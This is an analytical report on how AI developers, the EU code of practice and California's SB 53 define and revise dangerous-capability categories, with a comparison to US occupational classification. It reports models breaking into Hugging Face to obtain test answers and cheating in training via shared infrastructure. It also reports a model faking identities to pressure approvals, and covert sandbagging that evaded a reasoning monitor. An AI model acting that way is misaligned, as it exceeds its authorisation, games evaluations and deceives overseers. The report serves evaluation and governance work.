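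Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, mainly because of what human testers found. Biologists gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert, and no expert gave it a 4. Testers found that it rarely produced new ideas, went along with badly framed questions and made overly optimistic plans. The chemists disagreed widely, with two comparing the model to a knowledgeable expert and a third giving it zero. Anthropic had already called the same conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

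Here too, the problem was with the tests rather than the category, but harder questions of the same kind would not fix it. Anthropic describes its RNA test as necessary but insufficient, since designing a sequence is only one step in a long project. The threshold covers the whole project, so the company needs a different kind of test.

The choice of threshold can also decide whether a model passes. Anthropic and OpenAI both use data from Dyno to test whether a model can predict which variants of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's threshold, which only requires a model to beat a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available AI model for proteins. Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold, which requires a correlation of 0.600 between predicted and measured results. Astra reached 0.528, while ESM-2 reached 0.288. The two companies give their models different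 data, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but Astra might well have passed a threshold like Anthropic's.

A test can be faulty even when models do badly on it. OpenAI retired two tests of the ability to design novel biological threats. Astra scored 0% on one and 11% on the other, which would have reassured an outsider who saw only the scores. But in the first test, some early versions of the model had used a label in the test environment to work out how many right answers each question had. The second test graded designs against another AI model's predictions rather than laboratory results.

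### Two responses to saturated tests of AI research

Anthropic did not run its automated AI research tasks on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It relied instead on its staff's experience with the model, on internal measures of research speed (many of them secret), and on an index combining many benchmark results. It concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It was less confident of this than in the past, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated and partly because it saw early signs that research might be speeding up.

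OpenAI had the same problem and wrote new tests. One contains 41 real bugs that came up in the company's own research experiments and took its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, below the level OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability, so OpenAI could still cite a test result when it said Astra had not reached the High threshold. Another test, MLE-Bench Revised, keeps the most informative of the old tasks, which should help link old and new scores.

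New questions were therefore enough to fix OpenAI's tests, at least for a while. They could also help Anthropic judge whether a model can replace researchers but, for the reasons given in the previous section, would not show whether AI is doubling the rate of progress.

In both biology and AI research, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made confident claims it had not checked, and this helped keep the model below the threshold in each area. If a later model stopped doing this, Anthropic might have to revise both verdicts at once, and its automated tests would probably give little warning.

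### Different verdicts from similar doubts

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of testing will reach the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyber, so the company could not make this assumption about its successor. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the company ran additional tests and found that the new model was better at cyber tasks but still below the critical level. The model card gives no cyber scores, so readers can't tell how far below.

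Neither the test nor the category had failed in this case. An alert threshold is meant to give one early warning, after which a developer needs a finer measure of how close the model is to the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's alert threshold for AI research can still give that warning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below it. The model averaged 1.27 on a set of research tasks where 1 represents human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro.

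Developers have no common way of reporting a doubtful result. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, but still gave the model stronger biological safeguards than it gave some less capable models. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's manipulation thresholds on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic called that result "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. OpenAI was unsure about Astra's cyber abilities and announced that it could not rule out the highest level. A table showing only which models had crossed which thresholds would leave out most of these details.

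### How OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability

OpenAI was still developing Astra when it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

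A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Exploits:** it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- **Attacks:** it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

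OpenAI's older tests were no help with this decision. It had retired the two it used for the High level because models had saturated them. Astra then scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting, on ExploitBench, a public test of turning 41 known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

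The most direct evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas or direct its research. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working exploit for a widely used browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

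Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. On its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so a higher difficulty rating did not always mean a lower success rate.

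| Evidence | Astra's result | How it bears on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | Known flaws only, and Astra may have seen some in training |
| OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench | Far ahead of Sol, with two unknown flaws found | Mostly known flaws, but none from its training data |
| OpenAI's supervised trials | Working exploits for a browser and an operating system | Closest to the exploits condition, though on few systems |
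| Irregular's FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 | Real systems, but no fully hardened ones |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | 9 of 10 solved at least once, 59% success on average | Long attacks, so closer to the attacks condition |

This evidence supports the exploits condition better than the attacks condition, and OpenAI's summary closely follows the wording of the exploits condition. OpenAI still had to read that condition a little loosely, since it refers to "many" systems and OpenAI describes success on two in its supervised trials. Irregular's less dramatic findings don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because Irregular tested without internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and let up to 64 copies share the work. The two may also mean different things by "hardened".

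Treating Astra as Critical was reasonable. The threshold also served its main purpose, because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards weeks before it was sure. But the rating is a poor description of what Astra can do. Someone who knows only that Astra is Critical can't tell whether it can plan and carry out a whole attack on a well-protected company. On another of Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion. That test has only 22 challenges, so the gap may not be reliable, but a single cyber rating wouldn't show this kind of unevenness.

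The scale also has no level above Critical, so if OpenAI's next model could run whole attacks that Astra can't, it would get the same rating. The scale has saturated much as a test can, but adding harder questions won't fix it. OpenAI could add another level or rate exploits and attacks separately. Separate ratings would be more useful if models often meet one condition well before the other, but Astra's results alone aren't enough to establish that.

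### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped a cyber evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, but not Astra.

The incident required both a high level of cyber skill and a willingness to do something nobody had authorised. Developers usually assess these separately. Google DeepMind's February 2026 card has separate entries for cyber and misalignment, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) puts cybersecurity in its section on misuse. A misuse category suggests a human attacker, but this incident had none. CSIS argues that dangerous capability and misalignment can converge when a model carries out much of a harmful task while pursuing goals its operators did not intend.

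Evidence from cyber tests now affects how OpenAI and Anthropic handle misalignment, so the boundary between the two categories has already started to shift. OpenAI designed Astra's cyber safeguards against both people who misuse the model and harmful actions that the model takes on its own. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

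Merging the two categories into one score would still be a mistake. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given very hard cyber tasks would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of runs, while Astra never did, although it is much better at cyber tasks. A combined score could have hidden both the rise in skill and the improvement in behaviour. OpenAI later added a caution to Astra's system card that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

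One incident is enough to show that a model can combine these skills with this behaviour outside a simulation, but not how often this happens or whether more skilled models are more likely to do it. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals and given them a task that called for hacking. Cases involving other companies' models came to light soon afterwards. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, a press report from August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system. The report also says the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. Nobody has published the number of comparable tests that passed without trouble, so the rate of such incidents can't be calculated from these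 cases.

### Would a better taxonomy have prevented it?

There is a good case that these were failures of security and monitoring, and that no change to the categories would have prevented them. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the evaluation, and its later tests suggest that those safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face incident. Meta's case arose because an outside testing company had set up its systems incorrectly. Nor would a new category have made anyone take an earlier warning more seriously. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI's models had exploited shared infrastructure to cheat in training weeks before the break-in. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the models had found a way to do it again.

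The danger was already known. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had listed escape from a computing environment. OpenAI already had research categories for autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, but it had not tied these categories to the necessary safeguards.

The taxonomy matters here because it affects which precautions a test seems to need. Testing a model with refusals and monitoring switched off is fairly safe if the only danger is a malicious customer, who can't use the model until it is released. It is much less safe if the model itself might cause harm during the test. If OpenAI's cyber threat model had given this possibility enough weight, it would have required stronger containment and monitoring during evaluations. OpenAI now says that the danger of a model acting on its own applies to internal development as well as to public release.

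The incident therefore supports a modest redefinition of the cyber category that widens its threat model. This doesn't require adding or merging categories, and old test scores would remain comparable because the tasks could stay the same. The change would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on it, and better containment would probably have prevented the break-in under almost any taxonomy.

Containment can't solve the problem of sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The models were following instructions, so this doesn't show that Astra would sandbag on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging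 by Astra.

This weakens every finding that Astra is below a threshold, including those on novel biological threats and AI research. OpenAI keeps sandbagging in its research tier, but sandbagging mainly affects how far anyone can trust low scores in the rest of the taxonomy. Google's October report covers deliberate underperformance in a subsection of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That placement is better because evaluators need to check for sandbagging wherever they rely on a low score.

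## Categories shared between developers and written into law

OpenAI could remove persuasion from its own framework without anyone else's agreement, but a category in a law or a shared code is harder to remove or correct. The two most developed lists of such categories are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and California's SB 53, enacted that September.

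### The EU code's four risks

The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four "systemic risks" that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
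- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

These categories are broader than most developers' own. Loss of control includes self-replication, deception, resistance to having one's goals changed, and AI that creates or improves other AI. Anthropic's separate categories for sabotage and AI research both fit inside it. Google DeepMind's merged category for misalignment and machine learning research also fits, so the merger didn't require any change to the code. The drawback is that readers could not tell from a single verdict on loss of control which of these dangers a model posed.

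The code puts the detail in a separate list of risk "sources": 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 other factors such as access to tools. The sources include automating AI research and a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. One source can contribute to several risks. Listing sources separately keeps capabilities distinct from harms, whereas the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues mixes them.

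Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They start with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. From these they compile a list of candidates, taking into account outside research, what they know about their own and similar models, and past incidents and near misses. They must also consider relevant information from the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules, and from its scientific panel. They then examine the nature and sources of each candidate and decide which are systemic.

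The AI Act's definition of systemic risk limits which risks can be added to the four already named. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, must significantly affect the EU market, and must be able to spread at scale. What meets the first condition changes as the most advanced models improve. If only the best models can be used to defraud thousands of people at once, that risk might qualify now. If ordinary models could be used the same way two years later, it would arguably no longer qualify, even though more criminals could exploit it. The four named risks stay on the list even if ordinary models come to pose them.

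For each named risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The highest tier on OpenAI's cyber scale is Critical, which Astra has reached, so OpenAI would have to add a tier if it used that scale to comply. For other risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A new risk can therefore enter the process before anyone knows how to measure it, whereas OpenAI's framework covers only measurable risks.

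### Who can change the EU list

A signatory can add risks for its own models but can't drop any of the four. The Commission controls the text of the list and appointed independent experts to draft the safety chapter. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance.

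The Code of Practice's list of named risks changed during drafting. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* describes five in that draft, including large-scale illegal discrimination. In the final version, discrimination appears only among the sources of risk and the examples of other risks to consider. OpenAI similarly moved some of its categories to a lower tier.

The four risks do not appear to have changed between July 2025 and early December 2026. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in late October, still interprets the code under its original numbering. EU legislators amended the AI Act itself in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The AI Office is at least following developments, and in November it presented a review of new capabilities, incidents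 and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Catastrophic risk in California

SB 53 has one overarching category, "catastrophic risk". The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

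- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots), so a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing out that a rival's foundation model gives them too.

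California's SB 53 and the EU code treat cyberattacks differently. The EU definition emphasises the help a model could give malicious people, while SB 53 covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight. A model that only advised a human hacker would therefore not seem to fit SB 53's definition, however much damage the hacker did. SB 53 also has no category for manipulation.

Only legislators can change the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the dangers that developers must consider. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three other definitions, which determine the models and developers that the law covers, but this review does not have to include the definition of catastrophic risk.

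Legislators had narrowed the definitions before passing the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that they merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The second change mattered within a year, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal think tank, concluded that three of the law's four kinds of incident did not apply. It doubted that the break-in qualified as the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

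California's law did not cover the incident because the harm fell below the law's threshold. A new category would not have helped, since the list already included a model evading its developer's control. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California does not appear to have amended the definition of catastrophic risk by early December.

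### One company, two lists

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to the requirements of California and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025 for SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

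OpenAI's legal document covers the four risks named in the EU code, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had dropped. It also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which the framework doesn't track. The table compares OpenAI's weapons category with those in the two legal texts.

| | Preparedness Framework | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The same four |
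| Help that counts | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: includes enabling experts to develop highly dangerous new ones | Significantly lowering barriers or increasing the possible impact | Expert-level assistance |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | None stated | Public information from sources other than foundation models |
| Scale of harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | No figure | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |

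A model that gave expert-level help with a nuclear weapon could fall under both legal definitions without crossing any threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would be large enough for California's definition but not for the framework's definition of severe harm. Anyone who reads that a model "reached the weapons threshold" therefore needs to know which document the threshold comes from.

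### The same words at different developers

Comparing one developer with another is harder still, because policies that share a label can cover different threats. METR compared twelve published policies in December 2025, before the revisions of 2026. Eleven mention biological or chemical weapons in some form, but only six name all four kinds of weapon in the EU category. Magic and G42, for example, cover only biological threats. Only nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds.

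Developers differ most in what they mean by "autonomy." Microsoft's category of "advanced autonomy" includes AI research and development. Magic, which makes AI coding tools, has one category for AI research and another for autonomous replication. Nvidia treats autonomy as one of the factors that determine a model's risk category, not as a danger in its own right. A model that could do a researcher's job but couldn't copy itself to another server might count as dangerously autonomous under Microsoft's framework without falling into Magic's replication category.

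The meaning of "cyber" varies less, but still enough to mislead. Most of the policies address attacks. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, lists malware under malicious use but also lists "insecure code generation" as a harmful output. Insecure code endangers the user, who may unknowingly install flawed software, and a model could become much better at hacking while writing safer code.

Developers also describe attackers differently. OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a "novice", whereas Microsoft gives a person with a science or engineering education as an example of a "medium-skilled" actor. The same graduate could fit both descriptions. Microsoft rates meaningful help for a medium-skilled actor with a known weapon as High, and its Critical level includes significantly lowering the barriers for low-skilled people. OpenAI has no separate level for people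 with less training than a novice.

Two scores in the same category may not be comparable if they come from different kinds of test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts tests by method and purpose instead of by danger. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers imitate attackers) and controlled trials with human subjects. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, a "safeguard evaluation" measures what it can still do with them in place, and an "uplift study" compares people who have the model with people who don't.

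Suppose one developer reports that its model completed 70% of a set of cyber tasks, and another reports 10%. If the first ran a maximal capability evaluation and the second a safeguard evaluation, the second model could still be more capable. The Forum's labels would show this difference between the evaluations. They also don't need to change when a danger category does, so a developer that splits "cyber" can still label every old and new result by purpose. But the Forum offers its taxonomy as a first step towards shared terms, and its labels can't reconcile two definitions of autonomy.

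### How much of the list to fix

A fixed list makes it harder for a company to stop assessing a danger. Of the twelve policies METR compared, only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's listed manipulation, but the EU code requires every signatory to assess it. OpenAI dropped persuasion and Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons, but the code would still require both companies to assess those risks. A company that declined to sign would have to show in some other way that it complied with the AI Act.

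The argument that shared categories make companies' reports comparable is weaker. The EU code fixes the names of four risks but lets each signatory set its own tiers, and SB 53 also lets developers define their own thresholds. Two companies can therefore both report on "cyber offence" using different tests, assumed attackers and cut-offs. MediaLaws objected that the wording of the code's second draft left providers wide scope for subjective judgement. To make reports truly comparable, regulators would also have to specify the tests, which go out of date fastest.

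Flexible lists also have a legal problem. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said its Preparedness Framework was ambiguously worded, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. If companies can be penalised for breaking their own rules, they have a reason to write rules that are vague or easy to meet.

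The strongest argument against fixed lists is that legislators and regulators act slowly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma: acting early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed. According to the report, California will probably need a response to AI that fully automates its own development, which SB 53 does not name as a danger. Corrections take even longer when states copy a law, because each state has to fix any flawed definition separately. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and a bill before the Illinois General Assembly repeats some of SB 53's findings almost word for word.

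An outdated entry on a fixed list mostly wastes effort on an unnecessary assessment, but a missing entry is worse because it can leave a serious danger without any legal duty attached. This favours a list of broad harms that companies cannot shorten, with a way to add to it quickly. The EU code comes closer to this than SB 53, because its signatories must search for further risks and consider what the AI Office tells them. Its weakness is that signatories decide whether a new risk qualifies, and recognising one means more work for them and possibly a delayed release.

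Thresholds and tests are better left flexible, provided that developers explain their changes. Both texts already require such explanations. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The EU code requires developers to record how and why their framework changed, and to reassess it every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. But neither requires a developer to assess the same model under both the old and the new categories, so outsiders may be unable to tell how much a revision changed the results, even if the company fully explains it.

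## Rules for adding, splitting and merging occupations

AI developers have few written rules for changing a category. OpenAI's five criteria determine which risks it tracks, but not when to split or merge categories. Government statisticians who classify jobs have such rules, and they publish their reasons for individual decisions. The US government now plans to revise its official list of occupations, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), once a decade. The Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a Department of Labor database, divides some SOC occupations further and has changed more often.

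### How the SOC works

The SOC covers all work that people do for pay or profit. It has four levels, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* illustrates with animal scientists:

| Level | Number in the 2018 SOC | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major group | 23 | Life, Physical, and Social Science Occupations (19-0000) |
| Minor group | 98 | Life Scientists (19-1000) |
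| Broad occupation | 459 | Agricultural and Food Scientists (19-1010) |
| Detailed occupation | 867 | Animal Scientists (19-1011) |

Agencies can publish at whatever level their data support. A survey that reaches too few animal scientists can still give a figure for life scientists, and other agencies' figures for life scientists will cover the same people. The levels also limit the damage from a revision, because splitting a detailed occupation doesn't change the broad total if both parts stay in the same broad occupation.

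An occupation is broader than a job. For example, a coronary care unit staff nurse counts as a registered nurse. The definition of each detailed occupation begins with the duties that all its workers perform. Some definitions also list duties that only some workers perform, or name similar occupations that are excluded. Such an exclusion would have helped with the 2023 list of dangerous capabilities, in which breaking out of a computing environment could count as either cyber-offence or self-proliferation.

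A committee of federal agencies recommends changes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that makes the final decisions. The committee works from ten classification principles, four of which settle most proposals:

- Each occupation belongs in only one detailed category.
- The committee classifies occupations by the work people do, and only sometimes by their skills, education or training.
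- At least one of two agencies, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau, has to be able to gather and publish figures for the occupation.
- Statisticians keep data series continuous "to the extent possible".

Five of the other principles deal with managers, supervisors, healthcare support workers and trainees. For example, apprentices are classified with the trade they are learning, but helpers are classified separately. The last principle creates residual categories for workers who fit nowhere else.

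The continuity principle was new in 2018. It has the weakest wording of the four, but the committee often cites it when it refuses to move an occupation to another group.

Six coding guidelines explain how to assign workers to existing occupations. Agencies classify workers by the work they perform and use the most detailed category they can. If a worker fits two occupations, agencies choose the one that requires more skill or, if the skill is equal, the one that takes more of the worker's time. A sales manager who also sells therefore counts as a manager if managing takes more skill. In some major groups, supervisors count separately from the people they supervise only if they spend at least 80% of their time supervising. A licence affects the classification only if the occupation's definition mentions one.

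AI developers need rules for deciding which categories exist and rules for assigning results to them. Even if a framework lists its categories clearly, testers may be unsure where to record a result that fits two of them, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

### What a proposer has to show

Anyone can propose a new occupation when OMB asks for comments. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), the notice that opened the current revision, officials listed eleven kinds of information they wanted. The most important is a description of the work, including which duties everyone in the occupation performs. Proposers should also explain how the occupation differs from existing ones and what should happen to any that overlap with it. The rest of the list covers:

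- the proposed title and the job titles in use
- the number of workers and the types of employer
- education, licensing and tools
- professional bodies and unions
- whether the occupation belongs to science, technology, engineering or mathematics

The committee sets no minimum size for an occupation. A small one concentrated in a single industry or area may be easier to measure than a larger one spread across the economy. Ease of measurement also depends on the source of the data, since employers can describe their workers' duties in detail, but people answering household surveys tend to be vaguer. The Office of Management and Budget's *Standard Occupational Classification Manual* (2018) gives the example of someone who reports "doctor" rather than "pediatrician".

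Most requests for new occupations fail because the work overlaps with existing occupations or because neither agency could collect the data. In its answers to comments from 2014, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the committee had declined to add patient access managers and specialists for both reasons, and added that it was too early to define their exact duties. The committee also declined to add web administrators because employers use the title for different sets of duties.

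These refusals suggest a useful test for AI categories. A new name in the press or a research paper doesn't establish that a distinct capability exists. Someone proposing a category for "agentic fraud", for example, should be able to say which tasks it includes, how they differ from those already under cyber or manipulation, and how to measure them.

### Residual categories

The SOC has to cover every paid worker, so people whose work matches no named occupation go into "All Other" categories, whose codes end in 9. For example, a protective service worker who fits none of the named occupations in that group goes into "Protective Service Workers, All Other".

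These categories also hold occupations that may later deserve a name. The 2018 revision created 70 detailed occupations: 27, including data scientists, came from residual categories, 32 from splitting named occupations, and 11 from merging them. The total rose only from 840 to 867, so 43 old categories disappeared.

Residual categories keep a new kind of work in the statistics while the committee decides whether to name it, although a reader can't tell from a category's total what work it includes. Lists of dangerous capabilities usually have no equivalent. OpenAI's research tier is for capabilities that the company has already identified, not for incidents and test results that fit no category. If developers kept a record of those, a series of similar entries would be evidence for adding a category.

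### One split and one merger

Before 2018, the SOC counted facilities managers as "Administrative Services Managers". A commenter asked for a separate occupation, and the committee added one to the 2018 SOC because the work was distinct enough to collect reliable data on.

The second of these kept its old name but received a new code, 11-3012 instead of 11-3011. Anyone who tries to continue the old series will notice that the old code is gone and that the category no longer covers the same people. OMB also changed the code for the whole group of computer occupations, two levels up in the classification, to draw attention to the effect on comparisons over time. AI developers could easily do the same. A company that narrowed "cyber" to attacks on well-defended targets could call the new category "cyber 2", so that nobody would accidentally treat its scores as a continuation of the old ones.

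The merger involved mathematical technicians. A commenter suggested combining them with statistical assistants. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC Responses*, which covers the second round of comments, the committee rejected this because it classifies occupations by the work performed. But it also decided that the agencies could not collect adequate data on mathematical technicians alone, so it merged them into "Mathematical Science Occupations, All Other" and kept their title as an example of who belongs there.

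The committee treated poor data as a reason to stop reporting mathematical technicians separately, but not as a reason to combine them with people who do different work. Similarly, if an AI developer can't test a capability well enough to reach a separate verdict on it, the developer can keep it in a broader or residual category without treating it as the same as whichever capability is easiest to measure.

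The Office of Management and Budget's *2010 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2009) records that statisticians first proposed a single occupation for software developers, then divided it into applications and systems software. They combined the two in 2018, and the manual lists this merger without explaining it. The committee replaced the old pair with software developers and a separate occupation for software quality assurance analysts and testers, so adding the two old totals does not give the figure for the new software developers category.

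The committee also reversed some of its own proposals after the second round of comments. It dropped a plan to add sustainability analysts because much of their work overlapped with that of environmental scientists and technicians. It also decided not to group journalists with writers and authors after commenters objected. These mistakes were easy to correct because the committee had published a draft before anyone used the classification to collect data.

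### Why every ten years

The US government first issued the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) in 1977 and revised it in 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. In 2009 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) announced that it would consider the next revision for 2018 and further ones every ten years after that. It chose this schedule mainly to coordinate the SOC with the industry classification, which changes in years ending in 2 and 7. Many data series use both classifications, and revising the SOC the year after an industry revision lets agencies adopt both changes together. The years 2018 and 2028 also each begin a new five-year set of results from the American Community Survey, a large household survey.

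The interval is therefore based on how much a revision would disrupt the many programmes that use the list, not on an estimate of how fast jobs change. AI developers coordinate little in this way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each revise their taxonomies on their own schedule, so a comparison between two companies that holds one month may fail the next.

Changing the SOC also takes years. OMB and the committee began work on the 2018 version in 2013 and finished in November 2017. They received about 300 comments in the first round and more than 6,300 in the second, which raised about 223 separate issues, according to the Federal Register's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System* (2017). About 88% of the 2010 occupations had no substantive change.

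The 2028 revision is still in progress. OMB took comments from June to August 2024 and proposed to keep the ten principles, the six guidelines and the 23 major groups unchanged. It asked about emergency dispatchers, a possible new occupation for care workers, and whether to combine production occupations that share duties. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* gives no date for the second notice, which will contain the committee's recommendations. At the end of April 2026, according to the Bureau's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update*, the committee was still reviewing the first round of comments. OMB plans to settle the structure in 2027, and agencies are due to start using it in 2028.

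### From the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to O*NET

O*NET has a different purpose from the SOC. It uses surveys of workers and other experts to describe what people in an occupation do and what skills, knowledge and abilities they need. Careers advisers, jobseekers and researchers use it. Its predecessor was the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the Department of Labor first published in 1939 and last in 1991. By then it described more than 12,000 occupations, far too many to keep up to date with regular surveys.

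O*NET uses the SOC's codes and adds a decimal point and two more digits where it needs finer detail. The number of occupations in this combined list, called O*NET-SOC, has moved both up and down:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2006 | The department cut the list from 1,165 occupations to 949 |
| 2009 | It added 153 "new and emerging" occupations, for a total of 1,102 |
| 2019 | The list had 1,016 titles, of which 923 carried data |

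The 2006 cut brought O*NET closer to the SOC, which then had 821 detailed occupations. Three years later, the department's researchers put much of the detail back. They looked for new and emerging occupations in industries the department considered important for growth, and asked whether the work differed significantly from that of occupations already listed. The 2019 version follows the 2018 SOC. Most of the 93 titles without data are residual or military categories.

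The number of occupations fell from 1,165 to 949 and then rose to 1,102, all within three years. Adding occupations to a list is easy, but maintaining them takes a lot of work, because someone has to survey the workers in each new one and keep the results current. An AI developer takes on the same kind of work when it splits a category, since each part needs its own tests, and tests of AI go out of date much faster than descriptions of jobs.

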